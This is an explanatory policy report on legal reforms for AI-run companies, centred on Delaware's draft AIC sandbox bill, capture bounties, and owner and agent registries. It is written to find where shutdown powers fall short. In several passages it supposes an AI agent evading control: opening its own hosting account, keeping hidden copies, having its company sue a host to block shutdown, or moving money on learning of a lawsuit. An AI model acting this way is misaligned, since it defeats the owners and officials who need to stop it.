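In March 2025 the Treasury issued an interim rule that exempts companies formed in the United States from naming their owners and excuses foreign companies from naming owners who are American. The ownership register is therefore nearly useless for finding the human behind an American LLC. A later administration could reverse the change by regulation, without a new statute.

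Even the original register would have been of limited use in an emergency, because it was not public. Police could search it, but a hosting company with doubts about a customer could not. Britain has had a public register of people with significant control since 2016, but a company can declare that it has no such person, as honest companies with many small shareholders do. An AI-run company could truthfully make the same declaration without attracting much attention.

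According to Markovic, Hoel and Aguirre also want a national registry of AI agents, with identifiers like licence plates that link each agent to a human supervisor. This would be more useful for a shutdown than a list of shareholders, because a host that noticed an agent attacking another computer could look up the identifier and telephone the supervisor. But an unregistered agent could be harder to spot than a car without a plate, since it may look like any other customer's program. The registry would therefore work only if hosts and banks refused to deal with agents that had no identifier, much as Arbel, Salib and Goldstein propose for A-corps.

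The two also want to ban AI reasoning that people cannot read, and to make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for harm. Readable reasoning could help investigators find out what an agent was planning and whether it had copies elsewhere. Extra liability would give developers a stronger reason to cut off a suspicious agent.

Hoel and Aguirre's remaining suggestion is to update the standards for banks. The Financial Action Task Force already expects banks to identify the humans who control a corporate customer, or the senior manager if they cannot find any. An AI-run company could therefore hire a human manager and give that name. Under updated standards, banks might, for example, refuse a company unless a human could show the power to overrule its software.

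This would reach further than any single state's company law, because the task force can pressure countries with weak rules by publicly listing them. It would also give countries less reason to register troublesome companies for the fees. But a company with bitcoin could still pay any host that accepted it.

### Rewards for capturing ownerless AI

Fagan's proposal deals with an AI whose owner no one can trace. Its creator might have lost track of it, another AI might have created it, or somebody might have hidden who owns it. Fagan worries mainly that such systems could earn untaxed income and undercut competitors who pay tax.

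Fagan borrows his rules from property law. If the AI is on a server that only one firm uses, it should belong to that firm, much as bees in a hive belong to the landowner. On a cloud service it is more like a wild animal, so the first to gain decrypted access owns it. Fagan sees no advantage in making the government the default owner, because it would still have to capture the AI to control it and would have less reason to hurry without competitors. He also rejects making the AI a legal person that pays its own taxes, because it could create untraceable copies and have them earn money for it.

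When capture costs more than the AI is worth, a government or charity could add a reward. If breaking the encryption cost $50,000 and the AI were worth $30,000 to a new owner, a single hunter would need a reward of more than $20,000 to profit. If two equally good hunters each spent $50,000 on an even chance of winning, the reward would have to exceed $70,000, because each would expect to receive only half the combined value of the AI and the reward. The losing hunter's $50,000 would be wasted. Fagan acknowledges this waste but thinks a reward is worthwhile when the benefit of capture exceeds the cost of the scheme.

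Fagan wants the new owner of a captured AI to improve it and put it to productive use, so capture would not ordinarily shut the AI down. It would still improve safety, because somebody would then have both the right and the means to stop the AI. For an AI that hacks or commits fraud, he proposes paying whoever first eliminates it or takes custody of it. This could speed up a shutdown considerably if nobody knew where the AI was running, because many people would have a reason to look for it.

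Someone could also secretly release an AI to collect the reward for catching it. Hunters would have to break into cloud accounts, which federal law and the hosts' contracts now forbid. Fagan suggests that both could change, but a hunter may not know whether an AI has an owner until after breaking in. Capturing one copy would not stop the others, and paying a separate reward for each copy would make it profitable to produce more.

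The proposal would not apply to Ruth's agent while her former company owned it, but it might if the company ended before anyone sold the agent or switched it off. Fagan's rule would therefore be more useful in a state that adopted mandatory dissolution, because some agents could outlast the companies that had owned them.

### The five reforms compared

The table assumes that authorities enforce each reform. The row on human control covers Hoel and Aguirre's proposal, which is stricter than existing rules on human directors.

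| Reform | What it closes | What it leaves open | Effect on a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI personhood | An AI owning property or suing in its own name; Ohio's bill would also bar AI managers | An ordinary company that follows a program's decisions | None directly; it mostly keeps blame on humans and companies |
| Mandatory dissolution without members | A planned zero-member LLC | Companies that own each other, paid owners, and states that keep the old rule | Supplies a legal ground, but stops the software only if someone takes over the company |
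| A human with real control | Companies with no owner, or with an owner who has given up control | Paid nominees, if nobody checks what they can do | Could be fast if the human has the authority and the passwords; otherwise it only assigns blame |
| Registers of owners and agents, with bank checks | Anonymous companies and agents, and their access to banks | False names, unregistered agents, and hosts that accept bitcoin | Shortens the search for someone who can act, but does not itself stop anything |
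| Rewards for capturing ownerless AI | An AI with no traceable owner | An AI that a company owns, and copies nobody has found | Could be fast for a dangerous AI; otherwise the new owner may keep it running |

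## Draft laws that would license AI-run companies and require an off switch

In contrast to Ohio's ban, a draft Delaware bill would let an AI agent serve as a company's legally recognised manager, provided that the company's owner swears it can switch the agent off. Argentina's president has proposed a law for AI-operated businesses that would keep two humans answerable for each one.

The Delaware plan began with a resolution that, according to Delaware News, asked the state's AI Commission to draft legislation by January 2026. In April 2026 the investor Mark Cuban wrote online that some state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency. Spotlight Delaware reports that Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the initiative. The text that followed, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June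 and leaves the sponsor's name blank.

The draft would confine the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) to a "regulatory sandbox", a programme in which businesses try something new under supervision and with exemptions from some rules. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test could run for up to 24 months.

### Who could form an AIC

Ruth could not apply in her own name, because an applicant must be an "entity" organised under Delaware law, which the draft defines to exclude human beings. She could apply through her ordinary LLC. If a Sandbox Committee approved, the LLC would form an AIC, become its only member and designate an AI agent as manager. Because a manager must be a "person", the draft extends that word to AI agents when it refers to an AIC's manager.

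The same definition limits whom an AIC may trade with. An AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty", which must also be an entity. Ruth's AIC could supply notebooks to offices but apparently could not sell one to an individual customer. The drafters may not have intended this, since they took care to keep consumer-protection law in force.

An AIC could apply to run any lawful business except banking. Spotlight Delaware asked the principal drafter, corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He chuckled and said "fair enough", but added that he did not think a company would do that in practice. The committee could refuse such an application or attach conditions to it.

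### The promise to switch the agent off

Each applicant must swear that it has "the technical and operational ability to terminate" its AI agent when the test ends, or sooner if the state suspends the test. It must also describe its emergency measures for stopping unauthorised activity by the agent, and submit plans for winding down if the applicant withdraws, the state removes the applicant, or the test ends as planned. The state bans on AI personhood and Ohio's bill contain no similar requirements.

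But the draft does not define "terminate". Ruth could close one hosting account and truthfully report that she had terminated the agent while a copy ran somewhere else. The draft doesn't address copies, backups or model weights, and it doesn't require the member to hold the passwords or rent the computers in its own name.

Nobody has to test the off switch either. The Secretary of State's office would have ten business days to review an application, and the committee would normally have to decide within 30 days of filing. The applicant swears only once, before the AIC exists, that it can shut the AIC down. If the agent opened its own hosting account three months later, Ruth's LLC might no longer be able to shut it down, even though its statement was true when it made it.

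The committee could fix much of this without new legislation, because it can add conditions and adopt rules. It could require each applicant to pass a one-hour suspension test and to repeat it while the AIC is in business.

The draft's rules on lawsuits would help a member who wanted to stop the agent. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could file and defend lawsuits, and *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) says it could sue "at the agent's direction". But under the draft, only the member may bring a case in the AIC's name to enforce its rights. If Ruth's LLC told the host to close the account, the agent could not have the company sue the host for doing so. The agent in a company without members might be able to do that.

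Keeping the agent off for a long time would be harder. The member would run the business after a halt, but because an AIC must have an AI manager, the member would have to designate a new agent within 30 days. Otherwise, the Court of Chancery could dissolve the AIC at the request of a creditor, the Secretary of State or the attorney general. A member whose investigation took three months would have to install a different agent or risk losing the company, and might be tempted to restart the old one.

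A founder could also weaken the member's control. An AIC dissolves when its member decides that it should, but the list of things that the operating agreement may not change omits this right. The agreement also sets the conditions for its own amendment. A founder could therefore remove the member's right to dissolve the company and require an outsider's consent for any amendment, much as Bayern suggested for ordinary LLCs. The application form need not ask for the operating agreement, though the committee could demand to see it.

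### Suspension without going to court

The Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary designates, would act as Sandbox Administrator. The administrator could "immediately suspend or revoke" a member's participation and order its AIC to dissolve without going to court. The draft also lets officials ask the Court of Chancery for a dissolution, which is the route Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe.

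The administrator would need only reasonable grounds to believe that the member had done, was doing or was about to do something on a list. The list includes crimes, deceptive trade practices, activity beyond what the committee approved, and anything "harmful to the interests of this State or its residents". The last item would cover a dangerous agent that has not yet broken any law.

The grounds concern what the *member* does, but the draft treats the AIC as a separate entity and the AI manager as the AIC's representative. If the agent sent false invoices without Ruth's knowledge, her LLC could use this wording to argue that it had done nothing. The administrator would probably reject that argument, since the list of grounds also includes activity outside the AIC's authorised purpose, and the committee could add further grounds by rule.

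Her LLC could appeal to the committee, which the Secretary of State chairs. The committee has ten voting members, and any official action needs six votes. The Secretary appoints two of the other members, and the draft does not require the Secretary to step aside. If those three voted to uphold a suspension, six of the remaining seven would have to vote to overturn it. The committee's decision could not be appealed.

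This arrangement would make it hard for an AIC to delay a suspension by suing, although the member might still bring a constitutional claim. The Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court is a voting member of the committee and would presumably have to withdraw if that claim reached the court.

The same arrangement offers little protection if the administrator is too slow to act. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, the Secretary of State who would run the programme, also promotes it. As Stan (2026) points out in *Delaware AIC*, she made the public case for the plan together with John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework for industry. An official who wants the experiment to succeed may hesitate to suspend one of its first participants.

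### One AIC from suspension to cancellation

Suppose Ruth's AIC is supplying offices when the administrator learns of the false invoices. The 120-day and 90-day periods below come from the draft, but the other dates are invented.

| Day | What happens to the company | What happens to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The administrator suspends the test and orders the AIC to dissolve | It runs until somebody switches it off |
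| 1 | Ruth's LLC appeals, and the administrator may put the suspension on hold | It might resume normal trading if the administrator does so |
| 10 | Known creditors receive notice and have at least 120 days to submit claims | It may help to run the business while the company winds up |
| 130 | The deadline for those claims passes | No rule requires it to be off |
| 140 | The AIC rejects a paper supplier's claim, and the supplier has 90 days to sue | No rule requires it to be off |
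| 230 | The supplier's time to sue runs out | No rule requires it to be off |
| 240 | Ruth's LLC pays the year's tax and files a certificate of cancellation | The certificate need not mention it |

The process could be shorter, because sending these notices is optional. It could also be much longer, because the draft sets no deadline for deciding an appeal or finishing the winding up. An AIC can also publish a newspaper notice that gives unknown creditors three years to sue. The company need not stay open for those three years, since creditors could later recover money from its member, up to the amount the member received when the company closed.

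Stopping the agent quickly therefore depends on what Ruth does on day 0. The draft does not expressly require her LLC to switch the agent off after a suspension, even though the LLC has sworn that it can. The administrator could fill this gap with an emergency rule, which would last 60 days unless the committee adopted it. The draft also gives the administrator no direct power over hosts. If Ruth refused to act, the state would have to ask a court to order the host to do so, as it would with any other company.

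Like a dissolved LLC in Iowa, an AIC may keep trading for a reasonable time while it winds up. Ruth's LLC would be in charge, but the draft does not end the AI manager's authority at dissolution. Ruth might sensibly leave the agent running to fill the remaining orders. If the agent were the reason for the suspension, leaving it running would defeat the suspension's purpose. The provision would be safer if it required a human to take over whenever the state had ordered the dissolution.

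An AIC must tell its registered agent how to contact both the AI and a human representative, and the registered agent must forward court papers to both. An AI that wanted to move money or start another copy of itself might therefore learn of a lawsuit against the company as soon as the human representative did.

When a test ends on schedule, a member that gave 30 days' notice has 60 more days to wind it down. A member that gave no notice must stop at once. The act would expire 36 months after it became law unless the legislature extended it. It contains no rule for an AIC that is still winding up when the act expires.

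### The company behind the company

The draft bars an AIC from being a member of another AIC, so Bayern's pair of companies that own each other would not work with two AICs. It might still work with an AIC and an ordinary LLC, because the draft does not bar an AIC from joining an LLC. Ruth's LLC is the sole member of her AIC. If she transferred her ownership of the LLC to the AIC, each company would own the other and no human would own either. The AIC may act only within its stated purpose, so Ruth would have to word that purpose broadly enough to cover owning the LLC.

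The draft also does not require a member's chain of owners to end with a human being. A member can be a Delaware LLC, corporation, limited partnership or statutory trust. Ruth's LLC could belong to two other LLCs that own each other, or to a memberless company in a more permissive state.

The committee might discover such an arrangement while reviewing the application, which must disclose the legal history of the applicant and its key personnel. A later change would be easier to miss. If the LLC sold its interest in the AIC, it would have to file the new member's name with the state. But if Ruth sold the LLC itself, the AIC's member would not change, so this filing requirement would not apply. The committee would have to adopt a rule requiring reports of such changes.

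Under the draft, the applicant must still name a human point of contact, and the registered agent must have the name, postal address, email address and telephone number of a human "member representative". By accepting the role, the representative agrees that Delaware courts have authority over them in cases about the AIC. A judge would therefore have someone to summon, which is an advantage over a company without members. But the draft does not require the representative to own anything or know any passwords, so a nominee could fill the role.

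Outsiders would also find an AIC easier to identify than most AI-run companies. Its name must include "AIC" or the full phrase, and before dealing with a counterparty it must disclose its registration number, the member's contact details and the date the test ends. A host that rented computers to the AIC would probably count as a counterparty, so it would know from the start that an AI ran its customer and whom to call if something went wrong.

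### When no member is left

The draft blocks the zero-member version of Bayern's method. An AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member, without the 90-day wait in the uniform act, and the operating agreement cannot change this. An entity stops being the member when it dissolves or goes bankrupt.

Suppose Ruth dies while her LLC is the AIC's member. The LLC still exists, so the AIC still has a member and the agent continues to fill its offices. If Ruth's personal representative doesn't fill the vacancy in the LLC within the usual 90 days, the LLC dissolves, and the AIC dissolves with it. The agent could therefore lawfully run the business for about three months with no human owner.

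After that, a legal representative of the last member "may" wind up the AIC, but nobody is required to. The member is responsible for correcting the AIC's public record when it becomes inaccurate, but no member remains to do so. The state might notice that reports have stopped arriving or that the point of contact no longer answers.

The Court of Chancery could appoint a receiver for good cause, and the draft does not restrict who may ask for one. Unlike Delaware's LLC statute, the draft also lets creditors and the attorney general apply for dissolution. The court could choose a different remedy, and a judge could presumably order the host to stop the agent without dissolving the company. Until somebody applied to the court, though, the agent could keep placing orders on behalf of a company that had already dissolved.

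An attempt to take control of the member could also leave the AIC without one. If a court appointed a receiver over Ruth's LLC and the LLC accepted this, the LLC would automatically stop being the AIC's member. The receiver might still be able to act as its legal representative, but the AIC would lose its owner just when an official was trying to stop the agent through that owner.

### The liability shield

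Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the sandbox's main attraction would be the chance to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. Membership alone would not make the member liable for the AIC's debts. The member would also have a defence against the argument that the AIC was only its tool or representative, if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time of the act.

To meet that condition, an AIC must be able to continue in business and pay its debts on time, and must have enough capital for its business. Its assets must exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum that the Secretary of State would set. It must also hold at least that minimum in cash or very safe short-term securities. Bitcoin would probably not count, so a court could freeze most of the reserve.

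The shield does not protect a member that used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or that let the AIC do business the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. "Wilful" is broader here than usual, since it also covers someone who didn't know that the conduct was of a prohibited kind but should have. The draft also presumes that an AI agent intended whatever it did and any consequences that a careful human would have foreseen, which would make it easier to hold the AIC responsible for an offence that depends on intent.

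Critics disagree about whether the shield is too strong. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would give its owners the intended protection. Jenkins objects that nobody should want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the shield looked too generous and lacked a developed justification.

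There is some reason to doubt the protection, because the text requires the member to contribute more money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce this duty. Suppose the minimum is $100,000 and Ruth's AIC has $150,000 in the bank, $60,000 of stock and $80,000 of debts. Its assets of $210,000 exceed the required $180,000. Then a customer sues for $5 million. If that claim counts in full as a possible liability, the AIC needs more than $5.18 million in assets, and Ruth's LLC has to contribute more than $4.97 million.

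Read literally, this duty to contribute would leave little of the liability shield. Another section states that the member is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", so a court would have to reconcile the two. Ruth would be further protected because the duty would fall on her LLC, which might own nothing else. The draft also requires the applicant to prove that it is adequately capitalised, but the draft's definition of that term was written for an AIC and does not fit an ordinary LLC well.

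The outcome matters for a shutdown because a member that might have to pay for the agent's mistakes has a reason to watch it and switch it off early. A member that can lose only the minimum capital may prefer to leave a profitable but worrying agent running. The exceptions for things the member should have known counter that incentive, and they probably give Ruth more reason to watch the agent than an ordinary LLC would.

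### Congress and the state's answer

On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer asking for documents about the AIC. According to TechSpot, Comer wanted details of safety assessments and industry's involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The governor's office told Ars Technica that it was reviewing the letter.

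Supporters had already answered part of the criticism. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware committee that studied the idea, told a June meeting that the investment bank Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock-trading platforms. He argued that nobody is clearly accountable when such agents go wrong. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that AI-run business will move offshore if the United States offers it no accountable way to operate there, and they list "the ability to shut a system down" among the benefits of the sandbox. The draft would let the state withdraw permission quickly, but shutting the system down would depend on the member's untested promise.

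Money is also a motive. Patibanda-Sanchez said in June that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Taxes and fees from companies already bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000, so even a thousand of them in the experiment would bring in only $1 million, about 0.05 per cent of that sum. A permanent version could raise more, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said she wants to move the AIC out of the sandbox and into ordinary law if the tests go well.

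Outsiders may find it hard to judge whether the tests have gone well. Quinn (2026) highlights in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that the draft would exempt the records participants submit from Delaware's freedom-of-information law. Other agencies could see the records, and the committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test. But a researcher could not request the description of an applicant's emergency measures to check whether they were adequate.

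On 19 November 2026, Quinn reported that the proposal was still a draft that nobody had introduced in the General Assembly. State Representative Cyndie Romer had told Spotlight Delaware that legislators would not consider it until 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house rather than a simple majority.

### Argentina's human representative and promoter

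Under President Javier Milei's bill, an AI-run company would still have a human representative and a human promoter, roughly the person who sets the company up. The promoter would have unlimited liability.

This is nearly the opposite of Delaware's approach. Suppose an AI-run company with $100,000 causes $5 million of damage. A Delaware member would lose only what they had put into the company, if limited liability protected them. An Argentine promoter could personally owe the remaining $4.9 million, which would give them a much stronger reason to keep a working off switch and use it at the first sign of trouble. As with paid nominees, a promoter with no savings would have less to fear.

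A court could order the representative to stop the AI, as it could order the member representative in Delaware. In both places, the order would stop the AI quickly only if that person could get into the accounts it ran on. Unlimited liability gives the promoter a motive to secure that access in advance but doesn't provide it.

Milei and Yuval Noah Harari are on opposite sides of this question. An Argentine company of this kind would need two humans, so it would not literally be one of the "corporations without humans" that Harari fears. His worry would still apply if those two humans only signed papers, because the AI could use the company's bank accounts and contracts whether or not a promoter was liable for the results.

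### Who can stop a company run by blockchain software

Quinn notes that several states already recognise businesses governed through blockchain software, but that Delaware's draft is unusual in making an AI agent the manager. Wyoming passed a law for organisations like Ooki DAO in 2021, and the Marshall Islands followed in 2022. Both treat a DAO as a kind of LLC.

Wyoming requires that people be able to update the smart contracts a DAO uses, so the unchangeable pools of Tornado Cash would not qualify. A court could therefore order the members of a Wyoming DAO to change its software, but the change may require a majority vote of anonymous token holders. In the Marshall Islands, too, a DAO's registered agent can accept court papers without controlling the program, and the people who do control it may live elsewhere.

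Delaware's draft would at least identify one organisation that had sworn it could stop the software. If Ruth's LLC failed to stop it, the state would know whom to pursue, but it would still have to find the host.
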